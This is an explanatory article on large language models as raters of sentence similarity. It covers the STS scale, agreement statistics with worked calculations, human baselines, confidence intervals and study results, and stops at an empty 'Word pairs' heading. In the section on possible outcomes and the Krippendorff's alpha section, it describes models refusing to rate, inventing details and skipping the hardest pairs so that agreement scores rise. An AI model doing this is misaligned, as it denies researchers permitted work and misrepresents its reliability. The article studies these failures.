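# Large language models as annotators of text similarity: agreement with human ratings, refusals, invented details and vague answers

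## What is text similarity, and how do people and language models rate it?

Text similarity is how close two texts are in meaning. Linguists and computer scientists have collected human ratings of it for decades, and many of them now use a large language model to do the rating. A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to write text and follow written instructions. The person or model that does the rating is called the annotator. For example, an annotator might rate how close "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" are in meaning, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 5 (the same meaning).

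The official rating is 2. A reader who gave a higher rating was probably thinking of the nest and the flying together, while one who gave a lower rating may have thought that leaving a nest is the opposite of entering it.

### The scale from 0 to 5

The nest pair is a stock example from semantic textual similarity (STS), the standard task of rating how similar two sentences are in meaning. Agirre, Cer and colleagues (2012) introduced the task in *SemEval-2012 Task 6* as a pilot within SemEval, a series of public competitions for language-processing systems. It then ran every year up to the edition that Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017) describe in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*. Raters score each pair on a six-point scale, where each point has a short description and an example.

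| Score | Meaning of the score | Example pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The same meaning | "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin" |
| 4 | Mostly equivalent; the differences are unimportant | "Two boys on a couch are playing video games" and "Two boys are playing a video game" |
| 3 | Roughly equivalent, but something important differs or is missing | "John said he is considered a witness but not a suspect" and "'He is not a suspect anymore,' John said" |
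| 2 | Not equivalent, though some details match | "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" |
| 1 | Not equivalent, but on one topic | "The woman is playing the violin" and "The young lady enjoys listening to the guitar" |
| 0 | Nothing in common | "The black dog is running through the snow" and "A race car driver is driving his car through the mud" |

Some of these steps are harder to distinguish than others. The couch is plainly an unimportant detail, but the scale gives no general test of importance, and the Spanish data of 2014 and 2015 use a single point in place of 3 and 4. Abdalla, Vishnubhotla and Mohammad (2021), in *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related?*, object that the step from 1 to 2 is often unclear too. This is plausible, because two sentences on one topic nearly always share some detail. The definition of 0 also varies. In the 2017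 task it means "completely dissimilar", but on an earlier instruction page, SemEval's *Semantic Textual Similarity for English*, it means "on different topics". The example on that page pairs a horse ride at dawn with a remark about the beauty of sunrise, and the pair scores 0 even though both sentences refer to the same time of day.

The organisers meant the scale for people with no training in linguistics. For most of the 2017 data, Cer and colleagues hired raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, paid them a dollar for every 20 pairs, and collected five ratings per pair. The reference score, often called the gold score, is the average of the five. The average does not show how much the raters disagreed, since ratings of 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 and ratings of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 4 both give 2.4. One part of the 2017 data, made up of English sentences and their Spanish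 translations, had a single expert rater, whose ratings are the reference scores.

### Similarity and relatedness

Two words are similar if they mean the same thing or one names a kind of the other, as with "doctor" and "physician" or "mammal" and "elephant". They are related if their meanings are linked in any way. Abdalla and colleagues give "surgeon" and "scalpel" as an example of words that are related but not similar, and Cer and colleagues give "night" and "day". Two sentences are similar, in the strict sense, if one paraphrases or follows from the other. They can be related by sharing a topic, style, period or point of view, among other things. For example, a sentence about a lemon tree beside a house and one about a boy reading under the lemon tree are closely related, though neither paraphrases the other.

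A sentence and its negation are closely related but differ in meaning. "The clinic is open on Sundays" and "The clinic is not open on Sundays" share a topic and differ by one word, yet they cannot both be true. A rater who compares the claims might give the pair a 1 or a 2. Another might choose 3 because the sentences agree on everything except one important point. A rater who has relatedness in mind could fairly give it 4 or more. None of these raters is mistaken, because they are answering different questions, and the STS scale has no point reserved for contradiction.

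The SICK data set (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge) contains about 10,000 sentence pairs that people rated for relatedness on a five-point scale. Marelli and colleagues (2014), in *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models*, also collected separate judgments of whether one sentence in each pair entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. Ten people rated the relatedness of each pair. According to *Learning semantic sentence representations from visually grounded language without lexical knowledge* (2019), they saw examples of related and unrelated pairs but no description of the individual points on the scale. *Determining Semantic Textual Similarity using Natural Deduction Proofs* (2017) reports that contradictory pairs were rated slightly above average for relatedness. This may be partly because the data set's builders produced many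 pairs by altering sentences, for instance by adding a negation, which leaves most of the wording in place.

Official instructions have not always separated similarity from relatedness. SemEval's *Interpretable STS Annotation Guidelines* (2015), which cover matching parts of sentences, use a single "similarity/relatedness" score. Abdalla and colleagues object that points 1 and 2 of the ordinary STS scale also include relatedness, so they collected their own data set. Their annotators saw four sentence pairs at a time and picked the most related and the least related, rather than rating pairs on a numbered scale. A pair's score is the share of times people picked it as most related minus the share of times they picked it as least related, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

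They included 250 pairs that already had STS scores, 50 from each one-point band of the scale, and compared the pairs' ranking by similarity with their ranking by relatedness. In four of the bands, the correlation between the two rankings was between 0.19 and about 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings. These figures probably exaggerate the difference between similarity and relatedness, because pairs within one band have close scores, and even two rounds of similarity ratings would rank them somewhat differently.

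Asking people to rate only one aspect of similarity does not always make their ratings consistent. In *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) worked with data in which people compare two sentences on a single aspect, such as the number of people in the scene. One pair, describing two people and three people, got a 4 out of 5, while another, describing one person and two people, got a 1. Both ratings are defensible, because a rater can judge either how close the numbers are or whether they match. Zhang and colleagues set a rule that the same number scores 5 and a different number scores 1.

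### How a language model gives a rating

To get a rating from a language model, a researcher sends it a prompt, a written instruction that includes the two texts, and takes the number from the reply. The prompt that Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* is typical. It first describes the model as an expert in judging semantic similarity. It then states the task (rate two sentences between a stated minimum and maximum), lists four factors to consider, gives the sentences, and ends with a request for a single number with no explanation. Twelve graduate students rated the same items using the same instructions, without the opening line about expertise. Both the students and the models could give fractional ratings, such as 2.5.

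Two of the four factors, similar sentence structure and shared vocabulary, have little to do with meaning. An annotator who applied them would give a lower rating to the two sentences about a bird in a sink, which score 5 on the STS scale though they share hardly any words. The wording of the instructions, like the choice of scale, can change the ratings that both people and models give.

Zhang and colleagues wrote a longer prompt that described each point on a scale from 1 to 5, gave five worked examples with reasons written by people, and asked for a rating and a one-sentence justification in a fixed machine-readable format. They sent it to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both since replaced by newer versions, then averaged the two models' ratings with the original human rating and rounded the result.

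The justification was meant as a check on the rating, but it is a weaker check than it looks because the rating comes first in the worked examples. A language model generates text in order, so a justification written after the rating cannot have influenced it unless the model reasoned before replying. The justification can still help a reader spot a rating based on a misreading.

### Embedding models

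An embedding model offers a different way to get a similarity score. It turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a short formula then measures how close two vectors are. The usual formula is the cosine:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

Here **a** and **b** are the vectors of the two texts, **a** · **b** is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |**a**| is the length of **a**. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

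Cer and colleagues used crude vectors as the baseline for their competition. Each position stands for one word and holds a 1 if the sentence contains that word and a 0 if it does not. The cosine is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two word counts, with repeated words counted once. The bird sentences have 6 and 8 different words and share 3, which gives 3/√48, or 0.43. The clinic sentences have 6 and 7 and share 6, which gives 6/√42, or 0.93. This measure therefore rates the clinic sentences, which contradict each other, as much closer in meaning than the bird sentences, which describe the same event. Still, the baseline would have finished 23rd among the 44 systems that entered all the main tracks, so word overlap must predict human ratings fairly well in ordinary data.

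Modern embedding models learn their vectors from large amounts of text, so they can place "sink" and "water basin" near each other even though the two share no words. Their similarity score, the cosine, comes from a formula that always yields a number, so unlike language models they cannot refuse to answer or invent details. But the cosine comes without an explanation and is not on the 0 to 5 scale, so researchers usually check whether it puts pairs in the same order as people do. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people, 13 embedding models and nine language models on the same STS pairs, giving the language models the same instructions as the human annotators. The best model of each type came out close to the people.

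### Rating a pair and writing an answer

So far the model has read two texts and rated their similarity with a number, which researchers compare with human ratings. A model can also answer a question or compose a sentence, and people then rate how close its text is to a reference text. Teachers do much the same when they mark short answers against a key, and Cer and colleagues list short-answer grading among the uses of STS. The competition's 2015 data included 750 pairs drawn from student answers.

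Zeidler, Opitz and Frank (2022), in *A Dynamic, Interpreted CheckList for Meaning-oriented NLG Metric Evaluation*, used human ratings of sentence pairs to test metrics that grade machine-generated text. They took 939 pairs that people had already rated for similarity or relatedness, treated one sentence in each pair as the reference and the other as machine output, and used the human rating as the output's grade. They chose pairs that differ in a single respect, such as a negation, a missing phrase, or a swap of who does what to whom. They had seen a text generator make such errors when it turned a line in *The Little Prince* about a conceited man who inhabited a planet into one about a planet that inhabited the man. However, some of the grades are relatedness scores from SICK, so a sentence that reverses the meaning of its reference can still get a fairly high grade.

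If a language model is asked to rate similarity and returns no number, the researcher has a gap in the data. If a model is asked to write text and returns something useless, people can still compare it with the reference, so the failure is recorded as a low similarity score that looks like any other.

### What can come back

Suppose a model reads this text: "The city closed the Mill Street bridge in March after inspectors found cracks in two of its supports. Drivers now use the ring road." The question is why the city closed the bridge, and the reference answer is "Inspectors found cracks in the supports." The replies below are made up for illustration.

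| Outcome | Definition | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Usable answer | A definite reply to the question, which a rater can check against the reference | "Two of its supports had cracks." |
| Refusal | The model declines to give the answer, for whatever reason | "I can't comment on the safety of public structures." |
| Invented detail | A specific statement that neither the text nor the facts support | "A lorry hit the bridge in February and cracked two supports." |
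| Vague answer | A reply too general or too hedged to check against the reference | "There were some concerns about the bridge." |
| Mismatched answer | A definite answer to something else | "Drivers now use the ring road." |

The same outcomes occur when the model is a rater. When asked to score the nest pair from 0 to 5, it might refuse to judge without more context, call the sentences "fairly similar" (a vague answer), or grade each sentence's grammar instead (a mismatched answer). It might also reply "2, because both sentences are about swallows", which is an invented detail because neither sentence names a bird. A script that extracts the number will catch the refusal and the vague answer but probably miss the invented detail.

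A usable rating can still be wrong. The 5 for the nest pair is three points from the reference, but it is usable because a researcher can count it as an error of that size. Similarly, a detail that the text leaves out is not always invented. The model might mention that the Mill Street bridge crosses a river, which it does. The reply that mentions the lorry is harder to rate because it also contains the correct reason, so a person comparing it with the reference has to decide how much to lower the rating for the false half.

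## How is agreement between a model and human raters measured?

Researchers calculate how well a model's ratings agree with human ratings of the same items. There are many ways to do this, and the choice of method can change which model scores higher. Suppose people have rated five sentence pairs on the STS scale, and two models then rate the same pairs.

| Sentence pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
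| Human rating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Model A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Model A is always one point too high. Model B matches the human ratings on the first three pairs and swaps the last two. Eight common statistics give these results:

| Statistic | Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | How often is the rating the same as the human one? | 0% | 60% |
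| Accuracy within one point | How often is it at most one point off? | 100% | 100% |
| Mean absolute error | How far off is it on average? | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Pearson correlation | Do the two sets of ratings rise together in a straight line? | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Spearman correlation | Are the pairs in the same order? | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| ICC(A,1) | How much of the variation in ratings comes from the pairs, and how much from the raters? | 0.83 | 0.92 |
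| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | How much smaller are the disagreements than chance would produce? | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (interval) | The same, for any number of raters and with gaps in the data | 0.80 | 0.91 |

### Matches and distances

Exact accuracy is the share of items on which the model's rating equals the human rating, which is 0/5 for Model A and 3/5 for Model B. It suits a researcher who will use each rating as a label, but a miss by one point counts the same as a miss by five. If the human reference is an average, such as 2.4 from five people's ratings, no whole-number rating can match it, so the researcher has to round it first.

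Accuracy within one point is the percentage of items on which the model's rating and the human rating differ by 1 or less. Both models score 100%, so the statistic does not distinguish them here. A high score is also easy to get on a short scale. On a scale from 1 to 3, a model that always answers 2 is never more than one point off. On the STS scale, the same model would score 50% if all six ratings were equally common. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports that a model's score was within one level of the experts' combined score on 98.5% of 135 items. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the number of levels and how often the experts used each one.

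The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the difference between the model's rating m and the human rating h:

MAE = (sum of |m − h|) / n

Here n is the number of items. Model A's MAE is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 1.0 and Model B's is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.4. The MAE works with fractional ratings and is easy to understand because it is in scale points. It leaves out the direction of the errors, which the average of m − h shows. That average is +1 for Model A, which rates too high, and 0 for Model B, whose two errors cancel.

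### Correlations

The Pearson correlation, r, shows how closely two sets of ratings follow a straight line:

r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²)

The bars mark averages, and Σ means a sum over all items. The human ratings average 2, so their distances from the average are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Model A's ratings average 3 and have the same distances, which gives r = 10/10 = 1. Model B's distances are −2, −1, 0, 2 and 1. Multiplying each by the matching human distance gives 4, 1, 0, 2 and 2, which add up to 9, so r = 9/10 = 0.9.

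The Spearman correlation, ρ, uses only the order of the items. When no two items have the same rating, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Model A has the same ranks as the human ratings, so ρ = 1. Model B has two ranks off by one, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On a six-point scale, many items tie. The usual solution is to give tied items the average of their ranks and calculate a Pearson correlation on the ranks.

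Pearson and Spearman correlations can differ. If a model rated the five pairs 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 5, it would rank them correctly and Spearman would be 1, but Pearson would be only 0.74. Researchers usually prefer Spearman for embedding models, as El Assadi and colleagues do, because the models' cosines are not on the 0 to 5 scale.

Adding a point to every rating leaves both correlations unchanged, so neither can reveal a constant error. Correlations also depend on how widely the human ratings are spread. Among the three most similar pairs in the example, Model B's correlation is 0.5, though its ratings are the same as before. A data set with many obvious 0s and 5s will therefore produce higher correlations than one in which most pairs are hard to judge.

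### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares the variation between items with all the variation in the ratings. The absolute-agreement form also counts a constant difference between raters as disagreement. Li and colleagues prefer it to Pearson for this reason, and give the formula for a single rater, which in simplified notation is:

ICC(A,1) = (P − E) / (P + (k − 1)E + (k/n)(R − E))

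There are n sentence pairs and k raters. P measures how much the pairs' average ratings differ, R measures how much the raters' averages differ, and E measures the remaining variation. Each is a mean square, the sum of squared distances divided by the number of values free to vary.

For Model A, the averages of the human and model ratings for the five items are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Their squared distances from the overall average of 2.5 add up to 10. Multiplying by 2, the number of raters, and dividing by n − 1 = 4 gives P = 5. The two raters average 2 and 3, each half a point from 2.5, so R = 5 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 2.5. Their ratings differ by the same amount on every item, so E = 0. The result is 5/(5 + 0.4 × 2.5) = 5/6, or 0.83.

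For Model B, the pair averages are 0, 1, 2, 3.5 and 3.5, which give P = 2 × 9.5/4 = 4.75. Both raters average 2, so R = 0. The ten ratings have a total sum of squares of 20, of which the pairs explain 19. The remaining 1, divided by 4, gives E = 0.25. The result is 4.5/(4.75 + 0.25 − 0.1) = 4.5/4.9, or 0.92.

A second form, ICC(A,k), is the reliability of the average of k raters' ratings. It is higher than ICC(A,1) whenever ICC(A,1) is between 0 and 1, so a paper should state which form it uses. Some papers call the two forms ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k).

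Like a correlation, the ICC depends on the spread of the ratings. Li and colleagues compared models with people on sentence similarity and on the quality of summaries. The average error was nearly the same for both, about a tenth of the scale, but the ICC was 0.91 for similarity and 0.58 for summaries. An error of half a point on a five-point range matters little when the items differ greatly, but it can hide most of the difference between items of similar quality. Readers can see this effect when the MAE and the ICC are reported together.

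### Kappa and alpha

Two raters will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, κ, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of equal ratings. Pₑ is the share expected if each rater's ratings were shuffled randomly among the items. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Model B has Pₒ = 0.6 and Pₑ = 0.2, so κ = 0.5. Model A never matches the human ratings, and its kappa is −0.19.

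Plain kappa treats the ratings as unordered labels. Weighted kappa takes the size of each disagreement into account, and the quadratic version squares it:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed average squared difference) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

The expected value is the average of the 25 squared differences between each of the five human ratings and each of the model's five ratings. For Model A, the expected value is 5 and the observed value is 1, so weighted κ = 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. For Model B, the values are 4 and 0.4, so weighted κ = 0.90. The linear version uses absolute differences instead of squared ones and gives 0.44 for Model A and 0.75 for Model B. The choice of weights makes more difference here than the choice of model, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the paper names the weights.

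Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, writes as:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For ratings on a scale with equal steps, both are average squared differences. Alpha differs from kappa mainly in that it pools everyone's ratings to calculate chance disagreement, so it does not matter who gave which rating. For Model A, the average squared difference between any two of the ten pooled ratings is 5, so α = 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. For Model B it is 4.44, so α = 1 − 0.4/4.44 = 0.91.

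Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It has versions for unordered labels (nominal), ranks (ordinal) and equal steps (interval). In Krippendorff's example, where four people rate 12 items and leave some gaps, alpha is 0.74 in the nominal version, 0.82 in the ordinal and 0.85 in the interval. With two raters, nominal alpha is close to Cohen's kappa but not equal to it. For Model B, alpha is 0.55 and kappa is 0.50. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics, describes the two as equivalent.

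A model that refuses to rate the hardest pairs may get a higher agreement score from a statistic that tolerates missing ratings, because those pairs drop out of the calculation. None of the eight statistics shows this, so researchers should also report coverage, the share of items for which the model returned a usable rating.

### Ranking and fixed cut-offs

Model A is better for ranking because it correctly identifies the most similar pair in the set, while Model B does not.

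Model B is usually better at a fixed cut-off. If a researcher keeps every pair rated 3 or higher, pairs 4 and 5 qualify under both the human ratings and Model B's, but pair 3 also qualifies under Model A's. At cut-offs of 1 and 2, Model A again makes one false acceptance and Model B makes no errors. At a cut-off of 4, however, Model B wrongly accepts pair 4 and wrongly rejects pair 5, while Model A makes one error. A general measure of agreement therefore cannot replace a count of errors at the cut-off the researcher will use.

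*BenGER* (2026), which tests models on German legal reasoning, reports correlations because its purpose is to rank systems. It also reports the mean absolute error (MAE), to detect a model that is consistently too strict, and a separate kappa for pass-or-fail decisions.

Model A's error is also easy to correct. A researcher who has human ratings for a sample of pairs can see from the average difference that the model rates a point too high, and can subtract 1 from every rating to match the human ratings. This works only if the error is about the same across the whole scale, which the researcher should check on a second sample. Adding or subtracting a constant would not correct Model B's ratings, because it cannot change how the pairs are ranked.

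### High agreement with a low kappa

These statistics can differ widely in real studies. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges*, Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) used more than 13,000 comments from a workplace survey. A Claude model wrote 70 summaries of the comments, each with three themes, and gave each theme a name, a description and a quotation. People and five language models then rated how well these parts fitted together, from 1 (not aligned) to 3 (completely aligned). This task involves judging closeness in meaning, but it is not the STS task.

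The highest percentage agreement between a model and the human ratings was 79%, but kappa was only 0.34 to 0.44, and Spearman's correlation was only 0.50 to about 0.62.

Kappa was probably much lower than percentage agreement because people and models both gave most themes one particular rating. For Claude 2.1, agreement was 79% and kappa was 0.41. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement (Pₑ) gives (0.79 − 0.41)/(1 − 0.41), or 64%. If both raters had used the three ratings equally often, chance agreement would have been 33%, and the same 79% would have given a kappa of 0.69. Chance agreement would be about 64% if both gave the same single rating, probably 3 ("completely aligned"), to nearly four-fifths of the themes. In that case, a program that gave every theme a 3 without reading it would also have matched people nearly four-fifths of the time, but with a kappa of 0.

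Spearman correlation was higher than kappa because it depends on the order of the ratings, so a rating of 2 instead of 3 lowers it less than a rating of 1 would. Ordinal alpha, which also accounts for the size of a disagreement, was between 0.49 and 0.60. Bedemariam and colleagues describe values below 0.67 as low agreement, which fits poorly with their conclusion that the models are comparable to human raters.

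Two of the kappas also look doubtful. Claude Sonnet 3.5 has the highest kappa, 0.44, but a nominal alpha of 0.35, while Titan Express has a kappa of 0.35 and an alpha of 0.41. With two raters and this many items, kappa and alpha should be nearly equal, as they are for the other three models. These two kappas may have been swapped, so the study is weak evidence about which model is best.

Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. In the most extreme scenario in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, agreement is high and kappa is below zero. Suppose two raters sort 100 pairs into "similar" and "not similar". They both call 90 pairs similar, and each calls a different five of the remaining ten not similar. They agree on 90% of the pairs, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is −0.05. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites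 a milder, real case, a study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

In the example with 100 pairs, the low kappa is justified because the raters never agreed on a dissimilar pair, so there is no evidence that they can recognise one. Some researchers treat such low values as a fault in kappa and use alternatives such as Gwet's AC1, which James describes as more stable when one category dominates. Including more pairs from the rare end of the scale is a better remedy than changing the statistic. The percentage agreement will then no longer describe ordinary data. Reporting how often each rater used each rating is therefore useful.

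### The human baseline

Human raters do not agree perfectly with each other, so a model's agreement with them should be compared with their agreement with each other rather than with a perfect score of 1.0. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025), three experts scored 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing them with reference answers. The average kappa between two experts was 0.801, so a model with a kappa of 0.80 agrees with an expert about as well as another expert does.

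Han and colleagues call a model human-like if its average kappa with the experts is within one standard deviation of the average kappa between pairs of experts. This is sensible, but three experts give only three pairwise kappas, so their standard deviation could easily have been much larger or smaller. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* uses five experts and reports the full range of agreement between them. On one of its three scores, weighted kappa was 0.84 between the model and the experts' combined score, and between 0.74 and 0.90 for pairs of experts.

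That last comparison is slightly unfair to the experts, because the model faces a combined score and each expert faces one other person. Averaging cancels part of each rater's individual error, so almost any competent rater will agree better with an average than with a single person. If two single raters correlate at r, and their errors are independent and equally large, then one rater's expected correlation with the average of k others is:

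r / √(r + (1 − r)/k)

El Assadi and colleagues had two people rate 50 pairs from an STS data set, and their ratings correlated at 0.58. With r = 0.58 and k = 5, the formula gives an expected score of 0.71 for an individual rater. A model that always gave the average rating of a very large group of people, with no random error, would score √r / √(r + (1 − r)/k), or 0.93. It would score well above every individual rater, even though its ratings are only what people think on average. El Assadi and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Against the averaged reference ratings, the human score was 0.80 and GPT-5, one of the models they tested, scored 0.89. Such a lead shows that a model predicts the average well, but it does not show that the model understands the sentences better than a person does.

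To compare a model fairly with human raters, the researcher leaves out one person, averages the others' ratings, and measures how well both that person and the model agree with this average. The researcher repeats this for each person and averages the results. Including the person's own rating in the average would inflate the human score, because the rating would be partly compared with itself. With five raters whose ratings correlate with one another at 0.58, this would raise the expected human score from 0.70 to 0.81.

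The same problem arises when a paper gives only the reliability of a whole panel. In Li and colleagues' study, twelve students rated 25 STS pairs, and the ICC of their averaged ratings was 0.98. Converting ICC(A,k) to ICC(A,1) gives about 0.79 for one student. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated answers written by language models. The average correlation between pairs of raters was already 0.967, and the ICC of the panel's averaged ratings was 0.996. The single-rater figure is the appropriate baseline for a researcher who wants to replace one annotator with a model. Whether the model is good enough to do so needs a separate test.

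People can agree closely in their ratings and still be wrong. Two raters who both mistake relatedness for similarity will agree well, and a model that makes the same mistake will agree with them. James distinguishes reliability, which agreement statistics measure, from validity, which is whether the ratings capture what the researcher meant to measure.

### Sampling error

Human ratings are expensive, so many comparisons use only a few dozen pairs. A different set of pairs would have given a somewhat different correlation. The statistician R. A. Fisher's method shows how different it might be. It first converts the correlation to a scale on which the error is roughly the same size everywhere:

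z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

For a correlation of 0.75 on 50 pairs, z = ½ ln 7 = 0.973, and the standard error is 1/√47 = 0.146. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 0.687 to 1.259. The last step turns these limits back into correlations:

r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1)

The interval is 0.60 to 0.85. By the usual verbal labels, the true correlation could be anything from moderate to very strong. More pairs narrow it only slowly:

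| Number of pairs | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 to 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.60 to 0.85 |
| 500 | 0.71 to 0.79 |

With five pairs, as in the worked example, Model B's Pearson correlation of 0.9 has an interval from 0.09 to 0.99. Fisher's method is designed for Pearson correlations. Researchers also use it for Spearman correlations, but the interval is then approximate and usually a little too narrow. With either correlation, the interval accounts only for the choice of sentence pairs, not for variation from hiring different raters or running the model again.

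El Assadi and colleagues used Fisher's method to compare people with models. On the 50 STS pairs, the human score of 0.80 had an interval from 0.68 to 0.88, and they counted a model as significantly different if its score fell outside that interval. GPT-5's score of 0.89 is just above it. But this test treats the model's score as exact, although it comes from the same 50 pairs and has its own interval, from about 0.82 to 0.94. They also compared people with the best of 13 embedding models on each task, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

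Overlapping intervals do not show whether one rater is better either, because both scores depend on the same pairs and tend to rise and fall together. A better method is to draw 50 pairs at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and calculate the difference between the two scores. After this is repeated several thousand times, the middle 95% of the differences form an interval. If it includes zero, the data do not show which rater is better.

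## How closely do language models match human similarity ratings?

On pairs of English sentences, the best language models of 2025 matched human similarity ratings about as closely as people did, though the samples were small. Agreement seems lower for stories, experts' comments and policy documents, but people also disagree more about some of these texts, and each study measures agreement differently.

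### The first tests of ChatGPT

*Text Encoders Lack Knowledge* (Gatto, Sharif and colleagues, 2023) compared language models with their main alternative at the time, encoder models, which were then the usual kind of embedding model. The test used sentence pairs about health, politics and sport that require world knowledge. For example, a rater has to know what a hat-trick is to see that "She scored a hat-trick" and "She scored three goals" mean the same. ChatGPT and similar models scored 22.3% higher on average than the best encoder models.

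Wang, Wang and Nakov (2023) found in *Rethinking STS and NLI in Large Language Models* that language models were overconfident and did not capture disagreement between people. Even when people's ratings of a pair of texts varied widely, the models tended to give one answer with high confidence.

Embedding models have since caught up on ordinary sentence pairs, as the next comparison shows. It is harder to tell whether the problem with disagreement has also eased, because most later studies compare a model with an average or majority human answer. A model can match that answer perfectly without identifying the items on which people disagree.

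### Sentence pairs

El Assadi and colleagues gave people and nine language models the same instructions for rating 230 text pairs, with 30 to 50 pairs taken from each of six data sets. Four sets were in English, one in Arabic and one in Russian. The human raters were three of the study's co-authors, all men aged 20 to 35 with experience in language processing. Two of them rated each English pair, and one rated each Arabic or Russian pair.

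Scores are Spearman correlations with each data set's original human ratings, multiplied by 100. People averaged 76.5. The best language model, Mistral Small, averaged 75.0, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were within 0.1 of that. GPT-5 averaged 73.0, and the other five language models averaged between 67.1 and 71.3. The best of 13 embedding models, Jasper, averaged 77.1.

| Data set | Pairs | People (95% interval) | GPT-5 | Best language model | Best embedding model |
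|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK, English | 40 | 82.6 (69 to 91) | 68.5 | 72.9 | 94.1 |
| STS 2012, English | 50 | 91.2 (85 to 95) | 83.2 | 87.8 | 92.0 |
| STS Benchmark, English | 50 | 80.4 (68 to 88) | 89.3 | 89.7 | 90.9 |
| STS 2022, English | 30 | 78.4 (59 to 89) | 67.8 | 81.6 | 82.9 |
| STS 2022, Arabic | 30 | 67.5 (42 to 83) | 57.1 | 57.1 | 40.9 |
| STS 2022, Russian | 30 | 58.7 (29 to 78) | 71.9 | 78.6 | 69.5 |

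The "best" model in the table differs from row to row, which makes the models look slightly better than they are. Even so, people did better than all nine language models on SICK, on STS 2012 and in Arabic, but worse than all nine on the STS Benchmark, a popular selection of pairs from the yearly competitions.

GPT-5 was nine points ahead of people on the STS Benchmark and 14 points behind them on SICK. Testing it only on the STS Benchmark would suggest that it rates similarity better than people do. That benchmark's ratings have been public for years, so models may have seen some of them in training. SICK's ratings are public too, but they measure relatedness, and contradictory pairs in SICK score slightly above average. A model that treats a negation as a large difference in meaning would rank those pairs too low. Both explanations are possible, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm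 either.

The human scores may also understate how well people can do this task. The original instructions for many of the data sets are not public, so El Assadi and colleagues wrote new ones based on the papers that introduced the data. Their raters therefore had to match ratings other people had made under somewhat different instructions.

### Are the differences larger than chance?

The gap of 1.5 points between people and the best language model is too small to be strong evidence of a difference. Fisher's method gives a standard error for each of the six human scores. Because the six sets contain different pairs, these combine into a standard error of about 3.3 points for the average. The human average of 76.5 therefore has an interval of roughly 70 to 83, which includes the averages of Mistral Small, both versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the best embedding model.

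Some differences between people and models on single data sets look more reliable. Eight of the nine language models score below the human interval on SICK, and seven do on STS 2012. But the interval for GPT-5's score of 68.5 on SICK runs from about 47 to 82, so it overlaps widely with the human one. Resampling the pairs might still show that people are better on SICK.

The abstract of the study reports a larger gap, 81.2 for people and 76.1 for the best language model, but that average includes two other tasks, so the gap is a poor guide to how well a model rates sentence pairs. Most of the difference comes from reranking, in which the annotator judges which documents are relevant to a query. People scored 88.3 on reranking and the best language model scored 78.0. On classification the scores were almost equal, at 79.1 and 78.9.

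### Arabic and Russian

In Arabic, the human score was 67.5, compared with 57.1 for the best language model and 40.9 for the best embedding model. El Assadi and colleagues may be right to attribute the human lead to cultural and contextual knowledge that the models lack, but the human score comes from one person who rated 30 pairs. Its interval runs from 42 to 83, well wide enough to include the language model's 57.1.

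On the Russian data, by contrast, eight of the nine language models scored higher than the human rater, and Mistral Small did so by 20 points. El Assadi and colleagues attribute this to faults in the data. Some texts contain page numbers or advertisements from the web pages they came from. Some reference ratings also treat two texts as identical although one adds a good deal of information, so a rater who notices the added information scores lower.

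Which language model ranks first also depends on the Russian set. Without it, Mistral Small's average falls to 74.2, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini both rise to 76.5, and the human average rises to 80.0. The human lead over the best language model grows from 1.5 points to 3.5. Since one flawed set of 30 pairs can change the ranking, the study does not show which model is the best rater.

### Word pairs

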